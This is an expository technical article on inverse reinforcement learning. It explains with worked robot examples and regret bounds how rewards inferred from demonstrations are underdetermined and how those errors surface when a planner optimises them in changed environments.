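# Errors in rewards inferred from demonstrations, and what happens when they are optimized in new environments

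## Inferring a reward from demonstrations and reusing it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring a goal from demonstrations of behaviour, such as the logged trips of a human driver. These methods express the goal as a reward function, which gives each situation a number according to how good or bad it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

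Engineers use IRL when people find it easier to do a task than to specify what doing it well means. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. A designer could reward every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but this covers slowing down and leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind. The designer must balance each added aspect against the others by trial and error. Ordinary drivers already strike this balance when they merge, and IRL is a way to infer it from recordings of them. In an early application that drew wide attention to the field, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

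A planner can also optimize an inferred reward in an environment the demonstrator never visited, such as a new road or building. Much of the interest in IRL comes from this possibility.

### States, policies and returns

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels across a campus. The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines by its states, actions, distribution of starting states, dynamics, reward function and discount factor. For the robot, a state could be the square it is on and whether it still holds the parcel, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. For example, on an icy path, a move north might end one square to the east one time in ten. "Markov" refers to the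 assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The states, actions, starting states and dynamics make up the environment. The reward is separate, so an engineer can carry it from one environment to another.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A robot that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step that has gone by:

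G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ below 1, early rewards count for more than late ones. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step on the pavement. It takes three such steps, gets a reward of 10 for handing over the parcel, then parks and gets no further reward. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58.

That figure can also be calculated from occupancy, the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state. On this trip, occupancy is 27.1 per cent on the pavement, 7.3 per cent at the door and 65.6 per cent parked. Multiplying each share by the reward in that state, adding the results and dividing by 1 − γ again gives 4.58. An error in a state's reward therefore distorts a policy's return in proportion to the policy's occupancy of that state, and has no effect on the return if the policy never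 goes there.

### Copying the actions

Policy copying is a simpler way to use demonstrations. It learns the demonstrator's action in each state directly, so it needs neither a reward nor the dynamics. Its standard form, behavioural cloning, is supervised learning on state-action pairs. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. An engineer collects pairs of states and the actions the expert chose in them, then picks a family of models, such as neural networks. A loss function measures how far the model's predicted actions are from the demonstrated ones, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make that loss small over the whole data set. The campus robot's model would take a square as input and return a probability for each move.

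Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) count Carnegie Mellon University's driving system ALVINN among the earliest successes of imitation learning in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*. Its network had 30 by 32 input units for the camera image, one hidden layer of five units and 30 outputs. It drove a vehicle across North America. The familiar weakness of cloning is drift, in which small mistakes carry the vehicle into states that the demonstrations rarely cover, where the model predicts less well.

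### Fitting a reward

IRL methods differ a good deal in their mathematics, but Arora and Doshi fit many of them into one template:

1. Propose a reward, usually a weighted sum of features such as "on pavement" or "parcel delivered".
2. Find the policy that is best under that reward.
3. Compare that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and go back to step 2 until little difference remains.

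Step 2 takes most of the computing time, because it means solving a complete planning problem on every pass.

Suppose a lawn on the campus lies between the depot and the door. The pavement route around it takes five steps, and the route straight across takes three. A human operator with orders to keep off the grass drives the robot along the pavement in every demonstration. The learner's input doesn't include these orders, and its first proposed reward is −1 for each step on either surface and +10 for delivery. Without discounting, the pavement route is worth 5 under this reward and the lawn route is worth 7, so the best policy crosses the lawn.

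The demonstrations contain five pavement steps and no lawn steps, while the policy takes three lawn steps and no pavement steps. A common rule changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the demonstrated count and the policy's count. With a step size of 0.1, the pavement weight rises from −1 to −0.5 and the lawn weight falls from −1 to −1.3. The delivery weight does not change, since both routes end in a delivery. The total reward is now 7.5 for the pavement route and 6.1 for the lawn route. The best policy therefore matches the demonstrations, and the loop ends after one correction.

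### The maximum-entropy objective

Real operators are less consistent. They cut a corner now and then, and a reward that makes the detour strictly best leaves the shortcut unexplained. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart introduced and which Gleave and Toyer describe as the most popular formulation, handles this by modelling the demonstrator as someone who pursues return but also randomizes. Its objective is

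min over θ, max over π, of H(π) + θ · [F(π) − F(D)]

Here F(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy π, F(D) is the discounted total of each feature averaged over the demonstrations, and θ contains one weight per feature. These weights also define the reward r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in state s.

H(π) is the causal entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices at each step given the current state. A policy that always makes the same move in the same state has an entropy of zero. With this term, the model gives worse actions lower probability but never zero, so it treats an occasional shortcut as a mistake. An older version maximizes the entropy of whole trajectories instead. When outcomes are uncertain, that entropy also includes unpredictability in the dynamics, which biases the policy towards actions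 with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

The other term weights the gap between the learner's feature totals and the demonstrator's. For fixed weights, F(D) contributes only a constant, so the inner maximization is step 2 of the loop, planning under the current reward with a bonus for randomness. The outer minimization covers steps 3 and 4. It lowers the weight of any feature the learner collects too much of and raises the weight of any it collects too little of. At the solution, the totals match, so the gap term is zero, and the policy is the most random one that achieves those totals.

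In this model, the size of a penalty is inferred from how often the operator slips. Suppose the only choice on the campus is whether to cross the lawn or take the pavement. If the operator crosses the lawn on one trip in twenty, the inferred reward for the lawn route is lower than that for the pavement by ln 19, or about 2.9. If the operator never crosses the lawn, the fit keeps improving as the lawn penalty grows, so no finite value fits best, and the final number depends on when the engineer stops the updates or how tightly they bound the weights.

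If the true reward is a weighted sum of the same features, any policy that matches the demonstrator's feature totals also earns the demonstrator's true return, whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward. This result applies to behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations were given. It does not guarantee that the inferred weights are correct, and an engineer who reuses the reward in a new environment relies on those weights.

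### How an environment can change

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) identify five things that can differ between training and use: the starting states, the mechanism that turns states into observations, the way hardware or software carries out the policy, the dynamics, and the mechanism that produces rewards. They distinguish these from changes in which states an agent visits, since a new policy can change those even when the environment stays the same. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule create new scenes without changing the environment, but replacing that rule with random moves does change it.

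The mildest change for the campus robot is a new depot, which leaves the dynamics as they were. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls transfer to new starting states trivial to guarantee, but this result assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. If the learner has only a few dozen recorded trips, a new depot can put the robot on paths that appear in none of them. A new destination alters the reward itself, so what the robot learned carries over to the next customer if it was "reach the address on the label" rather than "reach door 12."

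When the dynamics change, the same action in the same state leads to a different outcome, for example because of ice or a heavier load. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) mention the mass and friction of objects in a robotics lab and the road conditions in a driving simulator. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, none of the standard models of demonstrator behaviour can guarantee that an inferred reward keeps the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that there is no guarantee even when the old and new dynamics are very similar.

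A new environment may also contain kinds of object or terrain that were absent from the original one. Suppose the next campus has flower beds and the first had none. The feature "on flower bed" totaled zero in the demonstrations and under every policy the learner tried, so the loop left its weight at its initial value. If that value was zero, the robot gets no penalty for driving over flowers. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that if two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward mostly depends on the algorithm's inductive bias, the assumptions that fill in where data are missing.

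A new environment may also add or remove a constraint, such as a fence. Formally, this changes the dynamics or the available actions, but removing a constraint also opens options that the demonstrator never had the chance to refuse. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) gives the example of an expert who demonstrates how to bake a cake in a particular kitchen. Two rewards that produce the same baking are interchangeable while the robot stays in that kitchen, but they can lead to different behaviour in another kitchen that offers options the first one lacked.

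### Why a reward might transfer, and the difficulty

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the first methods in the field. Ng and Russell expected a reward to transfer better than a policy because the reward defines the task, while a policy is one way of doing it in one environment. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them calling the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

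Arora and Doshi credit Russell with a practical version of the argument. A slight change in the noise of the dynamics can make a learned policy unusable, with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward remains as valid as before. Osa and colleagues give the working example of a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a reward for foot placement from expert demonstrations. This reward let the footstep planner generalize to different terrains.

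All this holds for the true reward, but IRL produces an inferred one, so Villin and colleagues write that a reward can transfer "in principle". The learner fits the reward to the states the demonstrator occupies in one environment, and the planner then optimizes it over whatever states it can reach in another. Some of those states may lie outside the support, the set of states in the data, where the gap between the inferred and true rewards, called the reward extrapolation error, can be of any size. Agreement elsewhere does not limit the harm. Arora and Doshi point out that two rewards that differ for only some state-action pairs may produce considerably different behaviour, and they recommend measuring the error by how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward.

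The lawn example shows how large that loss can be. Suppose the operator's true reward is −1 for a pavement step, −20 for a lawn step and +10 for delivery. Building works lengthen the pavement route from five steps to twelve, while the lawn route takes three. Under the inferred weights of −0.5 and −1.3, the penalties total 6 for the detour and 3.9 for the lawn, so the robot crosses the grass. Under the true reward, they total 12 for the detour and 60 for the lawn. Regret, the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy used, is 48, although the inferred reward reproduced every demonstrated trip.

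## What demonstrations fix about a reward and what they leave open

The robot that crossed the grass had inferred a reward of −1.3 for a lawn step when the true reward was −20, and no demonstration contradicted it. At −0.5 per step, the five-step pavement route has a total reward of −2.5, which is better than the three-step lawn route whenever the reward for a lawn step is below about −0.83. Lawn rewards of −1.3, −20 and −1,000 all meet that condition, so the operator's trips set an upper bound on the lawn's reward but no lower bound.

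### The condition for an optimal demonstrator

Suppose the demonstrator is optimal and always takes the same action π(s) in state s. Let V(s) be the return the demonstrator can expect from s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of taking action a once in s and then going back to the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator is optimal in every state exactly when no such one-step deviation pays:

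Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a

Ng and Russell wrote this condition out for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state. Let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's actions, and let Pₐ hold the same probabilities when the agent takes action a everywhere. The demonstrator's values satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Taking a for one step and then resuming the policy is worth R + γPₐV. The immediate reward R appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

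(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

In words, the states that follow the demonstrator's action must be worth at least as much, on average, as the states that follow a.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies these inequalities, because their left side is then zero. Every policy has a return of zero, so the demonstrator's policy is as good as any other. Constant rewards also satisfy the inequalities, as do positive multiples and sums of rewards that satisfy them. The inequalities therefore leave infinitely many rewards, and researchers have proposed many rules for picking one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) builds on a newer approach that postpones this choice and computes the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal.

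### The maximum-entropy gradient

The maximum-entropy model does exclude the zero reward, unless the demonstrator acts at random, because it predicts random behaviour from anyone with nothing to gain. How it treats each state becomes clear when the reward is a table with a separate entry r(s) for every state. Each state is then its own feature, and the feature totals are simply discounted visit counts. Let μ_D(s) be the demonstrator's average count for state s, and μ_π(s) the count that the learner's current policy π would produce in expectation. The objective that the learner minimizes becomes

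L(r) = max over π of [H(π) + Σ r(s)μ_π(s)] − Σ r(s)μ_D(s)

A small change in r(s) affects L directly, through the two sums, and indirectly, by changing the best π. The indirect effect is zero to first order, because π already sits at a maximum. The slope of L in r(s) is therefore μ_π(s) − μ_D(s), and a step downhill with step size η is

r(s) ← r(s) + η[μ_D(s) − μ_π(s)]

This applies the earlier rule for feature weights to one state at a time. The visit counts are the only information from the demonstrations that the update uses.

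### Visited, avoided and unreachable states

In states the demonstrator visits, the update adjusts the rewards until the learned policy's expected visit counts match the demonstrator's. The data therefore inform the rewards of these states, but only relative to each other.

μ_D(s) is zero for a state that the demonstrator could reach but avoids. The learner's policy always has some chance of visiting that state, so every update lowers its reward, but by less each time as the learner comes to avoid it too. For example, if an operator always takes a pavement route instead of a lawn route, the two routes start with equal rewards, and the step size is 1, then the gap between the rewards is about 5.3 after 100 updates and 7.6 after 1,000. As with the lawn penalty earlier, no finite value fits best.

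The downward push on reward is also weak in places the learner's policy rarely reaches. If the policy reaches a courtyard only after three wrong turns, each with a probability of 0.05, the expected count is 0.000125 per trip. At that rate, 10,000 updates lower the courtyard's reward by 1.25. If the reward started at zero, the courtyard would end up only slightly worse than neutral, regardless of what the operator thinks of it.

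The inequality for an optimal demonstrator gives the ceiling on an avoided state's reward more exactly. Suppose the robot could leave its route, walk d steps to a state x, collect r(x) once and stop there. Let C be the discounted reward it would collect on the way, and V the return it gives up by leaving. The demonstrator's choice not to go implies

C + γᵈr(x) ≤ V, so r(x) ≤ (V − C)/γᵈ

In the earlier delivery trip, the return is 4.58, the discount factor is 0.9 and each pavement step has a reward of −1. The ceiling on r(x) is then about 32 if x is 10 steps away, 110 at 20 steps and 334 at 30. A room at the end of a long corridor can therefore have a very large inferred reward without contradicting any demonstration. The ceiling depends on how much return the agent would have given up to visit x in the demonstration environment, and in a new environment the same visit may require giving up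 almost none.

When an excursion passes through several avoided states, the ceiling applies to the sum of their rewards. For example, the demonstrations are compatible with a reward of +100 for a courtyard if the only gate to it has a reward of −100. The robot could collect the +100 without going through that gate on a campus where the courtyard has a second entrance.

If no policy can reach a state in the demonstration environment, the demonstrator and the learner both visit it zero times. When the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state, the data therefore don't constrain that state's reward, and it stays at the initial value the engineer gave it, as with the flower beds on the second campus.

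*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that, for an optimal demonstrator, the reward of reachable but unvisited states can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily", because the rewards for leaving the visited region may have to offset the value of the states beyond it. Descriptions of IRL sometimes fail to separate these states from unreachable ones and call everything off the demonstrated path unconstrained. If the demonstrator is noisy enough to try every action occasionally, unlimited data eventually cover every reachable state, and only the rewards of unreachable transitions remain entirely unconstrained. With a few dozen trips, a noisy demonstrator leaves gaps much like those of an optimal one.

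### When part of the dynamics is unknown

To calculate a ceiling, the learner must know where the untaken action would have led. Suppose no robot in the recorded trips goes through a certain gate off the pavement. If the gate leads straight to the courtyard, the courtyard can't be worth much, or the operator would have used the gate. If it leads to a dead end, the learner can't infer anything about the courtyard from robots passing the gate. More recordings of robots driving past won't show where it leads.

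Lazzati and colleagues study this situation, in which the learner has a fixed set of demonstrations, and perhaps some trajectories from another policy, but cannot explore. They first relax the definition of the feasible set. The older definition requires the demonstrator's action to be best in every state, even those the demonstrator never reaches. Under their definition, a reward is feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the highest expected return from the given starting states. They prove that this is equivalent to imposing the optimality inequality only in states the demonstrator visits, whatever the agent would do elsewhere.

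Even this set is not learnable when the data leave part of the dynamics unseen, so they approximate it with two learnable sets, one inside it and one containing it. The inner set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every version of the dynamics that agrees with the data. The outer set contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under at least one such version. In the gate example, a high reward for the courtyard belongs to the outer set, because the gate might lead nowhere, but not to the inner one. No learnable pair of sets fits more tightly around the true one. An engineer can test a candidate reward against both sets in polynomial time. The data rule out any reward outside the outer set, but they are not enough to determine whether a reward between the two sets belongs to the true one.

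A reward of 0 for the demonstrator's action and −1 for any other always fits the demonstrations, because it makes the demonstrator optimal whatever the dynamics are. But it only restates the policy, without explaining why the robot took the pavement, so a planner on another campus can get only the old actions from it.

In their sample-size results, when a second policy supplies the data on dynamics, the number of demonstrator trips the basic algorithm needs depends on how often the demonstrator visits the least-visited part of its route, not on the accuracy the engineer wants. A deterministic demonstrator reveals its choice in a state the first time it appears there. After that, only trips that try other actions can narrow the set of possible rewards.

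### Potential shaping

Rewards keep some freedom even in states that the demonstrator visits all the time, because a learner can move reward from one moment to another without changing which policies are best. Potential shaping is the standard way to do this. It gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward of a step from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

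Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition from s to s′. The γΦ(s′) added on entering s′ cancels with the Φ(s′) subtracted at the next step, because the return discounts that step by another factor of γ. Over a whole trajectory, only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics.

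For example, suppose a robot can be in a yard or a shed, and the discount factor is 0.9. At each step, the robot can stay where it is or move through the door. The true reward is 1 for a step that ends in the shed and 0 for one that ends in the yard. Let the potential be 10 for the shed and 0 for the yard.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | 0 | 0 |
| Yard to shed | 1 | 1 + 9 − 0 = 10 |
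| Shed to shed | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Shed to yard | 0 | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 |

From the yard, going into the shed and staying there has a return of 10 under both rewards. From the shed, staying has a return of 10 under the true reward and 0 under the shaped one, while stepping out once and coming straight back has a return of 9 under the true reward and −1 under the shaped one. Shaping lowers every return from the shed by 10, so staying is still best. An observer who watches the robot enter the shed and stay there cannot tell which reward it is optimizing.

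Shaping remains harmless under new dynamics if the learner stores the shaped reward as a function of the state and the next state. Many learners instead store a reward for each state and action. Such a reward cannot depend on the next state, so it is the average of the shaped reward over the next states that followed each action in the old environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this averaged reward is equivalent to the original only under the old environment's dynamics.

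In the example, the learner would store 10 for "move" in the yard, −10 for "move" in the shed and 0 for staying in either. On the first campus this works perfectly. On the second, the shed door sticks, and one in five attempts to enter leaves the robot in the yard. The stored reward still gives 10 for every attempt, including the failures. Under this reward, staying in the shed is worth 0 and going in and out forever is worth about 4.7, so the robot leaves. Under the true reward, staying is worth 10 and going in and out about 4.2, a regret of 5.8. The next-state version gives 10 only when the robot gets in, and with it the robot stays in the shed.

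### Changed dynamics, discount factors and starting states

Under the noisy models of behaviour, the differences between rewards that fit the demonstrations are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If the demonstrator really follows the maximum-entropy model and the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, every reward that fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. The same holds for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected return. Skalse and Abate prove both results in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show how they fail when the environment changes.

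Their example of changed dynamics is a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, or one square above or below that, with equal probability, and the other three directions work the same way. One reward gives +1 for any landing in the column to the right and −1 for any landing in the column to the left. A second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and +2 for landing on either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both average +1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no behaviour there can distinguish them. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, an agent optimizing the first reward goes right, while one optimizing the second goes left.

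The general theorem uses a distance between rewards that is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when they are opposites. This distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other. If the dynamics change in even one state, two rewards that fit the same demonstrator can be at distance 1 under the new dynamics. The proof uses rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to state and action rules out the diagonal trick but introduces the sticking-door problem.

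Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble when the reward includes shaping. Suppose the robot can go from the depot straight to the door or pass a kiosk on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving the kiosk a potential of 100 adds 90 to the reward for the step from depot to kiosk and subtracts 100 from the reward for the step from kiosk to door. Discounting reduces the −100 to −90, so the two changes cancel. A planner with a discount factor of 0.8 reduces it to −80 instead, so the detour gains 10 that the true reward doesn't contain. With a potential of 1,000, the detour gains the same 10 if the discount factor drops only from 0.9 to 0.89.

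These results describe the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations, but they don't predict which one an algorithm will return. An algorithm that starts from zero and penalizes large weights is unlikely to give a kiosk a potential of 1,000, and the reward it returns may work well after a small change to the environment. The theorems show that fit alone can't guarantee this. Demonstrations under several different dynamics can shrink the set of fitting rewards.

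Changed starting states remain the exception if the learner has otherwise identified the reward. When every state is reachable, two rewards that rank policies the same way for one distribution of starting states do so for every distribution. But an optimal operator's trips do not identify the reward well enough to determine how it ranks policies. A reward in the relaxed feasible set can make any behavior optimal in places the operator never visited, and a new depot may be one of those places.

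### Thin coverage and wrong models of the demonstrator

The ambiguity described so far would remain with unlimited data. Real data sets are also small, which adds further errors. If a situation occurs on one trip in a hundred, an engineer needs about 300 trips to have a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once. With fewer trips, the learner may treat a place the operator uses occasionally as one the operator avoids.

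A neural network also assigns rewards to places no trip has reached. A table stores each state's reward separately, but a network computes them all from shared weights, so every update that improves the fit on the pavement also shifts the rewards elsewhere. Suppose all the demonstrated paths are 2 metres wide and the operator keeps to the middle. A network could fit these trips with a reward that rises by 1 for each metre between the robot and the nearest wall. That term never exceeds 1 on the paths, but it reaches 30 in the centre of a square 60 metres across, where it may outweigh the reward for delivering the parcel. A different network could fit the same trips with a term that levels off at 1. Demonstrations in wider spaces would correct this error but would not remove the freedom to shape the reward.

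A wrong model of the demonstrator can corrupt the inferred reward even in states that the data cover well, and more data may only strengthen the mistaken inference. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who travels to a cafe without knowing that it has closed. An algorithm that assumes full knowledge infers that the person wanted something else, such as a walk. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that treats her as optimal apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allows for procrastination never does. A wrong model can also predict behaviour accurately. If someone does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which they simply enjoy boring work is right 99 per cent of the time. Errors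 about which actions were available can make avoided states look disliked. If a fence kept the operator off the lawn and the learner's model omits the fence, the learner will infer that the operator dislikes grass. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, finds that the maximum-entropy model tolerates a wrong assumption about how random the demonstrator is, but that even a tiny mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics can lead to a large error in the inferred reward.

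## How planning in a changed environment finds the errors

Errors in an inferred reward start to matter when a planner optimizes that reward in an environment where a state the demonstrator avoided has become easy to reach.

### A corridor with a new door

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal at the end of a corridor. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, each step gives −1, and the direct route takes 4 steps, so its return is 6 without discounting. Another route passes through cell X and takes 6 more steps. Excluding the one-time value of passing through X, this route has a return of 0, so an optimal demonstrator avoids X whenever that value is below 6. As with other avoided states, the demonstrations set an upper bound on the value but no lower bound. Suppose the true value is −100, because the cell contains an open stairwell, and IRL infers 4.

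Then a builder installs a door that cuts the detour from 6 extra steps to 2.

| Route | Steps | Inferred return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before and after | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Through X, before | 10 | 4 | −100 |
| Through X, after | 6 | 8 | −96 |

The planner predicts a return of 8 through X and 6 on the direct route, so it goes through X. Its true return is −96, a regret of 102.

Neither the true value of X nor its inferred value has changed, only the number of extra steps needed to reach it. Any inferred value below 6 would fit the demonstrations, but only those above 2 would send the robot down the stairwell. The regret also jumps abruptly as the detour gets shorter. With a door that left a detour of 5 extra steps, the robot would still take the direct route and the regret would be zero, but with 3 extra steps the regret would be 103.

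Making a state unreachable can also expose an error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) describes an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent wrongly learns that C is better than B. It correctly goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the worst of the three. The usual test of a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Both this agent and the robot that overrates X would pass that test in the original environment.

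### A bound on the regret

Let e(s) be the inferred reward of state s minus its true reward. For a policy π in the new environment, let J(π) be the true expected return and E(π) the expected total of e along the way, discounted in the same manner. The return that the planner calculates is then J(π) + E(π). Let π̂ be the policy it chooses and π* the policy that is truly best. Since π̂ maximizes the calculated return,

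J(π̂) + E(π̂) ≥ J(π*) + E(π*)

Moving the terms around gives a bound on the regret:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E(π̂) − E(π*)

The regret is at most the total expected error on the planner's route minus the total expected error on the truly best route. In the corridor, the error e is 4 − (−100) = 104 at X and zero elsewhere. Only the planner's route passes through X, so the bound is 104. The actual regret is 102, because the planner's route has an inferred reward 2 higher than the best route's. In general, the regret equals the bound minus this margin. If the planner stops searching before it finds the best policy for the inferred reward, the bound grows by the amount of inferred reward it misses.

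Errors in places that neither the planner's policy nor the best policy visits do not affect the bound, however large they are. Errors that change both policies' total reward equally, such as a wrong value for the goal they both reach, cancel. The remaining errors are overestimates on the planner's route and underestimates on the best route.

Overestimates are harder to guard against, because the planner's route could lead anywhere. If the inferred reward never exceeds the true one, E(π̂) cannot be positive, and the regret is at most the amount by which the inferred reward undervalues the best route. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) prove a version of this in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* They show that planning with an inferred reward is nearly optimal if the reward is nowhere too high and gives almost the right values along one near-optimal policy.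 They add that the guarantee fails without the first condition. When both conditions hold, the inferred reward can be far too low across most of the building and still lead to a nearly optimal route.

The totals also depend on how often the robot can repeat an error. Suppose the robot receives X's reward on every entry, and the passage through X was one-way before the builder arrived. The new door opens in both directions. Stepping out of X and back in brings a penalty of 2 and an inferred reward of 4, so each lap adds 2 to the inferred total. With no discounting and no time limit, the robot never leaves for the goal, and each lap lowers the true total by 102.

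### The ratio of occupancies

With discounting, E(π) depends on the policy's occupancy d(s) of each state:

E(π) = Σ d(s)e(s) / (1 − γ)

The occupancy here is the planner's, in the new environment. At best, demonstrations control the average size of the error under the demonstrator's occupancy in the old environment, which is Σ d_D(s)|e(s)|. A change of measure connects the two averages by multiplying and dividing by d_D(s):

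Σ d(s)|e(s)| = Σ d_D(s) × [d(s)/d_D(s)] × |e(s)|

The ratio in square brackets measures how much more time the planner spends in a state than the demonstrator did. If it is at most K in every state, the planner's average error is at most K times the demonstrator's.

Suppose a state takes up 0.1 per cent of demonstration time and its inferred reward is 5 too high. It adds 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 to the average fitting error, which an engineer would barely notice. If the planner spends 80 per cent of its time there, the same state adds 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the planner's average error, 800 times as much. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error inflates the demonstrator's estimated return by 0.05 and the planner's by 40.

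In states the demonstrator never visits, d_D(s) is zero and the ratio is infinite. Even a perfect fit to the demonstrations then doesn't limit the planner's error, because the measure of fit multiplies the error in those states by zero. X is one of these states, and the planner enters it on every trip.

The ratio is finite in principle if the demonstrator is noisy. Suppose the operator enters X by mistake on one trip in 10,000. The planner enters X on every trip, which is 10,000 times as often. But a data set of 500 trips has a 95 per cent chance of containing no visit to X, in which case the ratio calculated from those trips would still be infinite.

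Zhao and colleagues show how this ratio affects the amount of data a learner needs. They study a fixed data set that records the states some policy visited and the expert's choice in each. The number of trips that is enough for their algorithm grows in proportion to the occupancy of the policy on which the reward must be accurate divided by that of the policy that gathered the data, averaged over states and actions. They also construct a family of problems in which every algorithm needs a number of trips that grows in the same proportion, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. Their accuracy measure compares each estimated reward with its counterpart in the feasible set. It does not determine which member of that set the expert was pursuing, so their results cover only the error from limited sampling, and the ambiguity remains even with enough data.

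The ratio also appears when an evaluator knows the true reward and wants to measure how far a learned one is from it. Gleave and colleagues introduce a distance called EPIC, which removes potential shaping from both rewards and then measures how well they correlate over a chosen set of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance runs from 0 to 1. They prove that the regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other is at most

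16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward used to score the policies. K is large enough that neither reward's optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution does. The bound holds for new dynamics, but only if the coverage distribution includes the transitions that both policies make there. Uniform coverage of all conceivable transitions always works, with K no larger than the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a robot with 100 squares and 4 moves, that limit is 40,000, so only a tiny distance gives a useful guarantee.

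*STARC* (2023), which proposes a general framework for such distances, criticizes the theorem on other grounds. The theorem bounds the absolute loss in return, but the loss relative to the total return available is usually what matters, and EPIC gives no bound on that. A more basic problem for someone inferring a reward from demonstrations is that they have nothing to compare their guess with when no demonstrator made the transition, whereas an evaluator with a benchmark can look up its true reward.

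### Why maximization favours overestimates

A planner maximizes J(π) + E(π), so it can choose a route because the route is good or because the inferred reward overestimates its value. The more routes there are, the more likely that one is overestimated enough to be chosen.

Suppose the direct route is known to be worth 6, and the building also has some detours, each truly worth 0. The inferred value of each detour is unbiased but has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. A detour beats the direct route only if its value is overestimated by more than 6, or two standard deviations.

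| Detours the planner considers | Chance that it leaves the direct route | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 21% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 90% | 5.4 |

These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors, and the reward is equally accurate in every row. Lower rows of the table apply when the building has more doors, or when the planner searches more thoroughly or looks further ahead, because it then finds overrated routes that a weaker planner would have missed. Better planning therefore increases the regret here, although with an accurate reward it could only help.

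Errors in a real learned reward are rarely independent. A neural network that overrates one square of a courtyard probably overrates the squares next to it, so a hundred routes through that courtyard may offer only a few separate chances of a large error. Adding routes therefore raises the chance of a large error more slowly, but the error is worse when it occurs because the overestimates add up as the agent crosses many of these squares in a row.

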